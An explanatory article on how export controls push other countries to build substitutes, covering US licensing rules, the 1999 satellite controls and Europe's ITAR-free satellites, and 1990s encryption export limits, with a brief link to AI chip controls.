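# Export controls that led other countries to build their own supply, from ITAR-free satellites to Chinese AI chips

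## How can an export control lead other countries to build their own supply?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. States mostly use these controls to keep military technology away from rivals. In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and several prominent Americans tried to get round the ban with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. It now also covers much civilian technology, including advanced computer chips.

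A buyer who cannot get a restricted product, or who fears losing it, has a reason to make or buy something else. European satellite makers after 1999 and Chinese chip firms after 2019 are the usual examples. People disagree about how much of the new supply the controls caused and how much would have appeared anyway. The answer has begun to matter for artificial intelligence, because several proposals for supervising AI development depend on a few states controlling who gets advanced chips, which they can do only while nobody else can make good ones.

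### Licences, and how far American rules reach

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular exporter to send a particular item to a particular buyer. The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other items on its munitions list, and nearly everything on that list needs a licence. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

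In 2019, only 0.4 percent of American exports by value, about $6.3 billion, required a licence from the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials approved about 85 percent of the applications for physical goods, returned most of the rest without a decision, and denied just over 1 percent.

Those numbers understate the risk to a foreign buyer, because exporters often do not apply when they expect a refusal. A late licence can also do nearly as much damage as none at all. Agencies have 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president, who has no deadline. The average wait rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Early in 2025 Commerce stopped processing licences for months, as Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported. In CSIS's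 *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey by a Washington think tank, 56 percent of responding firms put their average wait above 180 days. Only 31 firms took part, most of them in semiconductors, and the trade associations that distributed the survey have an interest in faster licensing.

For a manufacturer outside the United States, ITAR and the EAR differ mainly in how they treat an American part after it goes into a foreign product. ITAR continues to control a munitions-list item after someone builds it into something else, and it lets the State Department revoke a licence without notice whenever it finds that "advisable", according to the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*. The owner also needs written American approval before reselling to any user or country that the licence does not name, under the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import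 of Defense Articles*. An exemption covers some transfers of components to NATO and a few other friendly governments, but it does not help a private satellite operator. These restrictions created a market for "ITAR-free" satellites, which contain no ITAR-controlled parts.

A foreign product generally falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that issues these licences.) For some items the threshold is zero. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China, for example, are covered if they contain even one American chip of a listed type, with some exclusions.

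The foreign direct product rules can also cover a product with no American parts, based on how it was made. If a plant in Taiwan uses American technology, or essential equipment derived from it, some of its chips need an American licence when they go to certain buyers. The Commerce Department added one such rule in August 2020 to stop Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, from having its chips made abroad.

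| Rule | What brings a foreign-made product under US control | What the maker must replace to escape |
|---|---|---|
| ITAR | One munitions-list part of any value | Every such part |
| EAR content thresholds | Controlled US content above 25% of value (10% or zero in some cases) | Enough US content to get under the threshold |
| EAR foreign direct product rules | Manufacture with specified US technology, software or equipment, for certain products and buyers | The factory's tools and software, as well as the parts |

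The last row is far more demanding for a manufacturer than the other two. A satellite firm can look for another supplier of a valve, but a chip factory that wants to be free of American rules has to replace machines that took their makers decades to develop.

### Two routes to a substitute

The country that an export control targets looks for a substitute because it has no choice. Third countries can still buy, but may decide that they would rather not depend on an American official's approval. Both responses were visible in the chip industry by late 2020. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Huawei's efforts to build phones without American chips and to set up a chip plant without American technology. In the same months Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch machine maker ASML, told investors that the firm was looking at non-American alternatives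 for some of its measuring tools, although nobody had cut it off. Engineers call this a design-out, which means redesigning a product so that it no longer contains the controlling country's parts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, traces such efforts among both allies and rivals to "the mere possibility of denial".

A firm in a third country can calculate whether replacing an American part is worth the money. Suppose a company sells 1,000 medical scanners a year at $10,000 each and makes $3,000 profit on each one, or $3 million a year. Every scanner contains a $500 American part. A Swiss part does the same job for $600, so switching would cost the company an extra $100,000 a year. If the US government refuses an export licence, the company loses a year's sales, and the $3 million profit, while it redesigns the scanner. Switching is therefore worthwhile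 if the yearly chance of refusal exceeds $100,000 divided by $3 million, or about 3.3 percent.

Suppose the Swiss part is also slightly worse, and customers will pay 2 percent less for the scanner. That costs the company another $200,000 a year, and the break-even chance rises to 10 percent. Suppose instead that the parts are equally good, but the American one costs $4,000 and the Swiss one still costs 20 percent more. The extra cost is then $800,000 a year, and the company should stay with the American supplier unless it thinks the risk is above about 27 percent.

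So buyers first replace cheap parts that can hold up an expensive product. They have much less reason to replace AI chips, which account for a large share of a data centre's cost, and a worse chip makes the whole installation worse. The risk of delay can also justify switching. In the first version of the example, a licence that comes three months late and loses a quarter's sales costs $750,000, so a 13 percent chance of such a delay is enough to justify the Swiss part. These calculations leave out the one-off cost of redesigning and recertifying a product, which discourages switching, and the risk that a small firm may not survive a lost year, which encourages it.

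In the model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant country gains influence by threatening to alter trade, and other countries protect themselves by reducing their dependence. The dominant country can end up better off if it commits itself to limits on coercion. In the scanner example, a believable promise of that kind lowers the chance of refusal, so the Swiss part is no longer worth the money. The dominant country's power also rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input, so the first small loss of share reduces that power most. According to an IMF essay (2026), an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure, so a substitute can matter politically long before it is the best product on sale.

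### Why losing a supplier can help a local industry

An export ban has much the same effect on the target country as a prohibitive tariff, a tax on imports so high that nobody imports. Econlib's *The Protectionist Beauty of Trade Embargoes* gives an example with the usual roles reversed. When China proposed to restrict exports of technology for making solar panels, the head of the American solar industry's lobby called the plan "Exhibit A" for expanding production at home.

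An export control can help local producers in the same way a tariff does in the infant-industry argument. Lumen Learning's *Justifications for Trade Restriction* explains that a new firm produces little, so each unit costs a lot, and established foreign rivals can undersell it before it grows. When an export control removes the best foreign seller, its customers have to buy elsewhere, and local makers get orders they would not have won on merit. The orders bring revenue and practice, and practice matters a great deal in industries where workers learn by finding out why the last batch failed. Customers who once had no reason to test a local product now help to fix it. Governments usually add subsidies and cheap loans, since dependence has become a security problem.

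A seller barred from exporting loses sales that would have paid for research. American exporters emphasize this loss, for instance in a US-China Business Council survey (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). The evidence is mixed, however. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation.

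There is good historical evidence that sudden protection from foreign competition can build an industry. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) compares regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815. The wars disrupted trade with Britain, then the leader in mechanised cotton spinning, and some regions were cut off more than others for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. The better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity and had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that.

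Juhász was wary of applying the result today. Firms now move technology and people across borders easily, so countries may catch up faster without protection, and the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier (American Economic Association, 2017). China is behind the frontier in advanced chips, so it meets that condition. The first caution may apply less here, because export controls are meant to stop that movement of technology and people.

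An export control also differs from a tariff in who decides how long it lasts. A government that sets a tariff can promise its own firms ten years of protection from imports. A foreign government decides when to lift an export control, so anyone investing in a domestic alternative has to consider that the best product may soon be back on sale.

The larger difference is that a tariff on foreign chips leaves a country's chipmakers free to import the best machines, whereas the United States has restricted both chips and machines since 2022. Chinese toolmakers gain customers as a result, Chinese chipmakers gain customers but lose equipment, and Chinese AI developers get worse chips. Import protection can also leave users with worse products. OpenStax's *Arguments in Support of Restricting Imports* reports World Bank advice to be very hesitant about protection in fields like computers, where many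 other industries need the best product available.

How far a substitute has come is easy to exaggerate, and it helps to separate three stages:

- **First working product.** Someone has made a version that does the job, perhaps in a laboratory or at a heavy loss.
- **Volume production.** Factories turn it out in the quantities customers need, at steady quality.
- **Parity.** The product matches the best on the world market, so that a buyer with a free choice and no subsidy might pick it.

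Years can separate one stage from the next, and newspaper reports of a breakthrough usually concern the earliest stage. American law sets its test for "foreign availability" somewhere around the middle, so a prototype does not qualify. The Commerce Department makes this finding, which can be grounds for reversing a licence denial, when a non-American item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective.

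### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, much of it American, and send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry company is TSMC, in Taiwan. The foundry builds up the circuits in layers on silicon discs called wafers. This takes hundreds of steps, and a small error at any of them can ruin the chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and a low yield can make even a well-designed chip far too expensive. In 2020 the United States led in design, while Asia had about 80 percent of foundry, assembly and testing operations, according to CNAS.

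Foundries rely on a few specialists for the tools that deposit, print, etch, clean and inspect a chip's layers. In 2020, a handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had nearly two-thirds of the market for these tools. Lithography machines print the patterns with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print most chips. ASML dominates the market for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a shorter wavelength to print finer patterns. An AI chip also needs memory beside its processor to feed it data fast enough. The leading designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and comes mainly from South Korean firms. A country that replaces one link in this chain still depends on the others. A domestic chip design, for example, is of limited use without a foundry that has the tools to make it.

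### What would show that a control caused a substitute

An export control caused a substitute if the substitute would have appeared later, or not at all, without the control. A substitute that appears after a control may still have had another cause. China had spent decades trying to make its own chips before the recent controls, with limited progress, so a new Chinese machine in 2023 might have resulted from the controls, the older programme or both. It is often more useful to estimate how many years earlier or later the substitute arrived because of the control.

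Claims about what controls prevented have the same problem. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on CoCom, the Western system of controls against the Soviet bloc, cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Soviet economy was also bad at absorbing the foreign technology it did obtain, and the article finds the two effects hard to separate.

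Better evidence needs a comparison, such as the one Juhász made between regions with more and less shelter. An earlier version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2014), also compared France and Belgium with continental countries that had gone without protection, and found larger cotton industries in the first two as late as 1850. For a modern control, one could compare restricted products with similar unrestricted ones in the same country, or check whether local firms' sales and research departed from their earlier trend when the rule took effect. Contracts and design records also help if they show that a buyer rejected an American part because of the licence. Statements from exporters that want looser rules, or from governments that want credit for self-reliance, are weaker evidence.

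The effect of a control may also differ by stage. A control on both chips and chipmaking tools can help local firms produce a working chip sooner, because customers who can no longer buy foreign chips turn to them. It can also delay those firms in catching up with foreign chipmakers, because they can't buy the machines they need to do so.

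## Did the 1999 US satellite rules create a European rival?

In 1999 the United States put commercial communications satellites back on its munitions list, mainly to keep missile-related know-how from China. Three years later the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began offering satellites that it said contained no ITAR-controlled parts. American firms lost market share in the same period, and critics of export controls have since cited the episode as an example of a country strengthening its own competitors.

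The European rival already existed before the 1999 rules. The factory in Cannes behind the ITAR-free model had been making communications satellites since the 1980s, and the first of its Spacebus series flew in 1985. There is decent evidence that the rules pushed orders towards that rival and gave European firms a reason to stop buying American parts, though on a smaller scale than the usual figures suggest.

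### How satellites went back on the munitions list

Before the 1990s the State Department controlled commercial satellites as munitions, although no other country did. American-built satellites could still fly on Chinese rockets under a deal that President Reagan signed in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the president waived the ban. *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (Mahon, 2008) counts at least seven waivers.

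The industry wanted the Commerce Department to take over satellite export licensing because its licensing was less restrictive. According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, the State Department gave up control of some satellites in October 1992, and President Clinton ordered it to give up the rest in March 1996. Four other agencies, including State and Defense, kept a vote on each licence.

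A month before Clinton's order, a Chinese Long March rocket had failed and destroyed Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral. Hughes, also American, had lost a satellite on a Long March in 1995. An insurance broker refused to insure more launches without an explanation, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee and invited engineers from Loral, Hughes and several other Western firms. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that no US officials took part.

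The Commerce Department decided that a licence it had already issued covered the committee's analysis. But the analysis was about a rocket, and rockets that launch satellites have much in common with ballistic missiles. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reports that the Defense Department concluded the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure.

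In 1998 Congress passed a defence act that returned all satellites and related equipment to the munitions list, with effect from 15 March 1999. The change is usually attributed to the Cox Report, which followed an investigation by a House committee under Christopher Cox, but Congress passed the act before the report came out in 1999. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the charges, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes, agreed to pay $32 million.

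A leak of rocket information to China thus led to a law that covered satellite sales to every customer. An American manufacturer now needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a buyer, brief the insurers (most of them in London), ship the satellite to a foreign launch site or help the operator fly it. Ryan Zelnio described these steps in a 2006 essay in The Space Review, *The effects of export control on the space industry*. The State Department rarely refused, but it was slow. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement, the permit required for these technical discussions, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

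### A satellite that China could launch

In 2002, Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building ITAR-free communications satellites, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one on 12 April 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. Alcatel won two large Chinese contracts in the same year. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) reported that the European Space Agency and the French space agency paid for part of the development.

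ITAR-free satellites appealed to customers mostly because they could be launched on Chinese rockets. A Chinese launch could cost as much as 40 percent less than a Western one, but American law barred satellites with ITAR-controlled parts from Chinese rockets. European satellites cost more than American ones, but an operator could save on the launch. Chinese operators bought European satellites because they had little prospect of getting American ones.

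Accounts of the project disagree about who owned it. Alcatel owned it in 2002. In 2005 Alcatel merged its satellite business with that of the Italian group Finmeccanica to form Alcatel Alenia Space. Thales, another French group, then bought Alcatel's share, and the company has been called Thales Alenia Space since April 2007. Hoffner writes that Thales Alenia Space bought out Alcatel in 2005, which confuses the merger with the later sale. The Cannes factory kept operating throughout, so the "Alcatel" satellites of 2005 and the "Thales" satellites of 2010 are the same product line.

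The State Department began investigating Thales Alenia Space's "ITAR-free" satellite line in 2008 because it suspected the satellites were carrying American hardware to China, according to SpaceNews. The dispute became public over W3C, a satellite that China launched. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite* explained that Thales refused to hand over design information, citing a French statute that forbids companies to supply documents to foreign investigators.

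Early in 2013 Thales said it had dropped the ITAR-free line. It blamed the State Department for stretching the munitions list to cover ordinary parts in order to stop sales to China, and European Space Agency officials agreed. In August the company changed its account, saying that since about 2000 several American suppliers had labelled ITAR-controlled parts as civilian, SpaceNews reported. Thales issued this statement after consulting the State Department, and the statement cleared the company of any violation, so both had reason to prefer the second account. Under both accounts, the Spacebus 4000, the best-known ITAR-free satellite, had contained ITAR-controlled parts.

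### Why a single chip could decide the matter

The law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform* notes that a single controlled part brings a whole foreign satellite under ITAR. The 1999 rules covered satellite components as well as complete satellites, with a catch-all for anything specially designed or modified for use in space. A satellite that cost $200 million or more could therefore be barred from launching on a Chinese rocket because of a part that cost a tiny fraction of that.

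The parts that caused trouble for Thales were microchips that can withstand the radiation in orbit, which corrupts or destroys ordinary electronics. Between 2001 and 2003, the American company Aeroflex shipped 100 of these chips to France, customised for the Spacebus 4000, and some were later launched from China. The State Department accused Aeroflex of 158 violations, including these shipments, and the company agreed to an $8 million fine, half of it suspended, according to SpaceNews. Another American chip company, Intersil, settled similar charges.

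Aeroflex had relied on Commerce Department guidance to classify the chips, although only the State Department could rule on whether ITAR applied. It had obtained a State Department ruling that one of its circuits was a munitions item, but then did not apply the same reasoning to similar products. The engineers in Cannes were in a worse position because they depended on what their American suppliers told them. They could make every decision correctly and still build a satellite that ITAR controlled.

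Alcatel replaced only some of the American parts in its ITAR-free satellites, although the satellites are sometimes described as containing none. It kept American parts that it believed came under the looser Commerce Department rules, including electronics that the satellite needed to survive in orbit. Alcatel could sell complete satellites to China this way, but it did not yet have a European supply of all their parts.

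European firms did replace some American parts. The clearest example is the SED-26 star tracker, a camera that uses the positions of the stars to work out which way a spacecraft is pointing. After the European Space Agency spent a year studying the effects of ITAR, the SED-26 was redesigned to replace its American components with French ones for error correction. The Air Force Research Laboratory learned this from a briefing, so the evidence is second-hand, but it is better than a fall in market share because it connects the export rule to a particular design decision.

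Other firms made similar changes. The European aerospace group EADS developed an ITAR-free satellite motor, and the British companies Marotta and Surrey Satellite Technology advertised ITAR-free propulsion equipment. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, told Via Satellite that it had cut its American purchases because of delays. It typically had 10 to 12 months to deliver a spacecraft's filters and could not spend three months waiting for a licence for a connector. European satellite makers were also writing ITAR-free terms into their contracts and penalising suppliers whose American parts caused trouble. A parts maker could therefore have reason to drop American suppliers even if it had no interest in selling to China.

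### The 2014 reform kept the ban on China

In early 2013, Congress allowed President Obama to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department, and the change took effect in November 2014. Most commercial satellites left the munitions list, as did thousands of types of parts. Exporters no longer needed a purchase order before applying for a licence, and they could send many items to NATO members and other close allies without one. The government also relaxed the rule that had restricted the Spacebus. Certain parts still on the munitions list stop being subject to ITAR once a manufacturer builds them into a satellite that Commerce controls, according to a presentation that Kevin Wolf, then a senior Commerce official, gave to the FAA.

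The reform did not help companies that wanted to sell satellites to China or launch them from there, because Congress had made the embargo a condition of the reform. Hoffner quotes Wolf as saying in 2016 that no American content, however minor, could go to China, "regardless of whether it's incorporated into a foreign-made item". The reform made it harder to build a substitute satellite for the Chinese market. Alcatel had tried to avoid ITAR parts while still using American parts that fell under Commerce rules. After 2014, a satellite bound for a Chinese rocket could not use American satellite parts under either set of rules.

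The reform addressed allied buyers' complaints about delays but left the restriction on China in place. The sales American firms lost in China resulted mostly from the embargo, which Congress intended, while those they lost in Canada or Saudi Arabia were a side effect of the 1999 law.

### How much business did American firms lose?

Zelnio named several customers who had turned to non-American manufacturers. Arabsat, a Middle Eastern operator, ordered two satellites from the European manufacturer Astrium in 2003 instead of its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada chose Astrium for a satellite after tiring of ITAR approvals, and Intelsat did the same in 2000. No Chinese operator had bought a satellite under American export rules since 1999, and at least six Chinese orders had gone to European and Israeli firms.

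He estimated the loss from the Chinese orders at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Satellite executives told him that American firms had also stayed out of three to six other competitions because they expected trouble with ITAR. Including those brought his total to between $2.5 billion and $6 billion since 1999, or roughly $360 million to $860 million a year.

Zelnio considered Alcatel the biggest winner, because its market share doubled from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. But the first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005, and the industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch. If Zelnio measured share by revenue, none of Alcatel's increase came from ITAR-free satellites. The three non-Chinese customers he named also all went to Astrium rather than Alcatel. They seem to have wanted to avoid an American main contractor and the conversations that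 would need a license, even if the satellite still contained American parts.

The Commerce Department collected broader evidence in two surveys that companies were legally required to answer. In the first, which the Air Force Research Laboratory analysed, 202 of 274 space businesses replied. They reported $2.35 billion in foreign sales lost to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. That equalled about 1 percent of the industry's total revenue but, by Hoffner's figures, 17 percent of its foreign sales. The State Department had denied only about 1 percent of applications, so firms blamed delay for most of the losses. More than a third said ITAR-free products had affected them.

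The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) drew on a much larger survey, with 3,780 responses. The 995 organisations that used the export control system for space products estimated their lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. In the chart that Hoffner reproduces, 223 respondents said that American rules had encouraged foreign organisations to offer ITAR-free products, and 257 said that the rules had led foreign buyers to design out American products or avoid buying them. One company wrote, "We are the supplier of last choice." The chart also shows that 128 respondents said the rules had contributed to new foreign competitors.

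The survey answers are American companies' opinions about why foreign customers and rivals acted as they did, and most of the companies wanted looser rules. Some also turned away business out of caution. One firm refused an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the magnets needed a licence, even though the customer said they did not. But the surveys may also have missed losses. The 2007 figure leaves out opportunities that never reached the point of a sale, such as tenders American firms could not bid on because the customer had specified "ITAR-free".

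The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for the industry, gave a much higher figure. It said manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 (SpaceWar, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, 2012). That is about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times what companies reported in the 2007 survey. Zelnio's range and the two surveys roughly agree, which suggests that actual losses were closer to several hundred million dollars a year.

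### Why the published market shares differ

Articles about the 1999 rules usually report a collapse in the American share of the satellite market, but they give different figures for its size, in large part because the figures measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Earlier US share | Later US share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites, booked at launch | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
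| Communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Communications satellites launched, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Communications satellite business, apparently by new orders | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | Flight International |
| Satellite exports | 75% (1995) | 35–50% (a later seven-year period) | International Business Times |

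The figures showing a fall from 75 to 45 percent come from the Satellite Industry Association, an American trade group, as reported by Flight International. The 75 percent is a ten-year average, but the 45 percent covers only 2000, when American manufacturers won 13 orders and European ones won 16. That is a very small sample. If two of the European orders had gone to American manufacturers, the American share would have been 52 percent.

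Revenue figures are steadier than orders, but they would show any effect of the rules two or three years later. Zelnio estimates that a satellite usually launches 20 to 30 months after the customer signs the contract, so revenue for 2000 reflects decisions from about 1997 or 1998, before the law changed.

Some accounts also cite a fall from 75 to 25 percent, but the source of the lower figure is unclear. International Business Times' *US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China* reported that the trade group's president gave a range of 35 to 50 percent for exports. Even that range, from the industry's own advocate and on the measure where American firms looked worst, is above 25 percent.

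### Did the rules cause the decline?

Hoffner thinks that the whole story of harm from ITAR-free satellites is overstated, and gives five reasons. They vary in strength.

The decline reversed while the rules were still in force. By 2009 the American share of manufacturing revenue was returning to its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, higher than before the 1999 law. Government reports and academic papers tended to stop at 2008 and so left out the recovery. Because of the delay between order and launch, customers had ordered the satellites launched in 2013 while ITAR still applied and before Thales gave up its ITAR-free line. The recovery is hard to reconcile with any claim that the rules had permanently driven buyers away.

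The US share doesn't prove that the rules did no harm, because it might have been even higher without them, as Hoffner accepts. The trade group's revenue series includes government satellites, at least in the years that the Air Force Research Laboratory used, so a few expensive American military satellites can raise the US share in a given year even if no commercial customers come back. The same problem affects the 63 and 41 percent figures that Hoffner criticizes.

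Hoffner also objects to the baseline. Critics of the 1999 law compare the years after it with 1996 to 1998, as though those years had been free of ITAR. But customers had ordered many of the satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 in the early 1990s, when the State Department still controlled satellite exports. This is largely right, although State had given up control of some satellites as early as 1992. However, the objection omits that ITAR was less restrictive before 1999 for firms that wanted a Chinese launch. Presidents waived the ban on exporting satellites for launch in China then, whereas from 1998 onwards the government blocked the export of one Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, for launch there. American firms had prospered under ITAR with waivers, which is weak evidence of how they would do without them.

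The telecoms crash is the best alternative explanation. Around 2000 the satellite phone companies Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled plans for a large constellation. American firms had supplied most of the satellites for such constellations. Iridium alone launched 88 between 1997 and 1999, which inflated the American total just before the rules changed.

The American share of all communications satellites launched fell by 19 percentage points between 1994–98 and 2002–06. Among geostationary satellites, the large and expensive ones that stay above a fixed point on the equator, it fell by 10. By this rough test, about half of the overall fall had to do with the end of the constellation boom. ITAR could account for some of the other 10 points, along with everything else that changed over the period.

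Dollar amounts lead to a similar conclusion. Worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing averaged about $10 billion a year in both 1996–98 and 2002–06, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. In the 2007 survey, companies attributed $588 million a year in lost sales to ITAR, which would explain a quarter of that $2.4 billion drop if every lost sale had been a satellite. Many were not, because space companies also export services and ground equipment. The true fraction is probably smaller, unless many customers avoided American firms without asking for a quote.

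Hoffner also argues that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by 2014, and that the most successful model, the Spacebus, had never been ITAR-free. Both points are true, but they show less than Hoffner suggests. A customer who chose the Spacebus in 2005 did so because Alcatel said it had no controlled parts, and American firms lost the order whether or not Alcatel was right. The line ended under pressure from American investigators, so demand for it may not have gone away. Its failure is much better evidence about supply, because after more than a decade of trying, Europe's leading ITAR-free satellite still depended on American chips.

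Finally, Hoffner argues that Europe and China would have expanded their space industries in any case, for security, jobs and technology. China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellite in 2000, and Europe was working on its own system, Galileo. The Air Force Research Laboratory's evidence supports this. European governments invested directly in commercial satellite manufacturing, and European firms introduced three new satellite platforms in about five years, while American firms had introduced none since 1999. Zelnio, who blamed ITAR for most of the lost contracts, also noted that France part-owned Alcatel and that foreign governments often influence which satellites their operators buy, and he wanted more research on both.

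People in the industry disagreed as well. Rob Peckham, a former president of the launch company Sea Launch, told Via Satellite in 2008 that ITAR had made a significant difference "in only a small percentage of cases". Lockheed Martin said it remained competitive, and had just built Vietnam's first communications satellite.

The evidence suggests that the 1999 rules had a modest effect. Because of them, American firms lost nearly all their Chinese business and some orders from allied countries, and European firms replaced a number of American parts. The rules probably caused less than half of the fall in American market share. Support from their own governments and the experience they already had helped Europe's satellite makers much more.

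### Did the rules hold China back?

American companies' losses are only part of the account, because the rules were meant to deny technology to China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the satellite controls for lessons about AI and concluded that they limited China's access to American technology only temporarily. Their effect weakened as satellite technology spread and became routine, and a determined rival could eventually obtain it. CSET attributed the temporary success to a supply chain concentrated in a few places, and expected controls to achieve much less where many interchangeable suppliers are spread across several countries.

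That reading seems fair, but it doesn't include a number of years, and it's hard to see how anyone could calculate one. Chinese operators could buy complete satellites from Europe and Israel throughout. Meanwhile, the China Academy of Space Technology developed its own large satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela, which Zelnio describes as wary of American export policy. China launched the Venezuelan satellite in October 2008, less than ten years after the rules took effect. By the stages set out earlier, the DFH-4 was then a working product with paying foreign customers, though this doesn't prove that it matched the best Western satellites. China had been building satellites before 1999 and already wanted its own industry, so the DFH-4 might have appeared at about the same time without the controls. In 2020, Hoffner still listed the effect on China's pace as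 a subject for further research.

### Has the ITAR-free label come back?

Thales Alenia Space, the European company that made the ITAR-free label famous, still buys from American suppliers. In April 2026 it called US technology restrictions "a risk, not a showstopper" and said that it continued to spend more than $100 million a year in the United States, according to Space Intel Report. A satellite with American parts could still be ITAR-free, because so many space parts have moved to the Commerce Department's list, but a satellite containing those parts could not be launched from China, which was the main use of the old product line. Thales Alenia Space's spending is not evidence of whether other European space and defence firms returned to advertising ITAR-free products in 2025 and 2026.

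## What happened when other technologies were restricted?

Europe's satellite makers were in business long before the 1999 rules, so the rules can't have created them. It is also hard to tell whether export controls led to the foreign encryption software of the 1990s or the Chinese supercomputer that topped the world rankings in 2016. Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemicals for South Korean chip factories are a clearer test, because one order covered three products and Korean firms largely replaced only one of them. The main counterexample is the Soviet Union, which spent decades trying to match Western computers it could not freely buy and never caught up.

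### Foreign encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and in the late 1990s a determined amateur could search them all, but no one could do the same for a 128-bit key.

Until the end of 1996, the US government treated most encryption products as munitions. It then moved commercial products to the Commerce Department's rules but kept limiting their strength. The export versions of the main American web browsers used 40-bit keys. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products if they committed to "key recovery", which lets an authorised third party obtain the key. American law didn't limit encryption at home, but few companies wanted to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners. The Clinton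 administration therefore hoped the export rules would influence the domestic market too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

Programmers abroad already knew how to write strong encryption. Swiss cryptographers had published IDEA, a method with a 128-bit key, by 1991. A survey begun in 1993 had found 656 foreign encryption products by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805, from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used strong methods such as IDEA, and the paper rated foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

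The debate over American export controls prompted the survey, according to Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, and a lobby group called Americans for Computer Privacy paid for some of it. Its product count also doesn't measure sales. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web, and some were older products that the survey had not previously listed. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, concluded that American software still dominated world markets. It added that some foreign products were weaker than their labels claimed, but customers had no way to check, so the label could be enough to win a sale.

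The German company Brokat is better evidence that the controls moved business abroad. It started in 1994 and sold software that raised the encryption in exported American browsers from 40 bits to 128. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a committee that advised the US government, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. American firms were losing sales of banking software because of one restricted component, much as a satellite maker could lose a sale because of a single chip.

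Other foreign firms used the American rules in their advertising. Data Fellows of Finland told customers that its technology did not fall under ITAR, and JCP of Britain called American export versions "crippled". Some of the foreign supply belonged to American companies, including Sun and RSA, which bought expertise abroad and kept it there, where they could sell strong encryption under looser laws.

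Foreign encryption would almost certainly have spread without the controls. The methods were public, and a small company could write the software without a factory or rare equipment. When the US government held a competition for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, ten of the fifteen entries came from abroad, and in 2000 it chose a Belgian one. The controls seem to have affected which companies won customers much more than whether anyone outside America could make encryption products.

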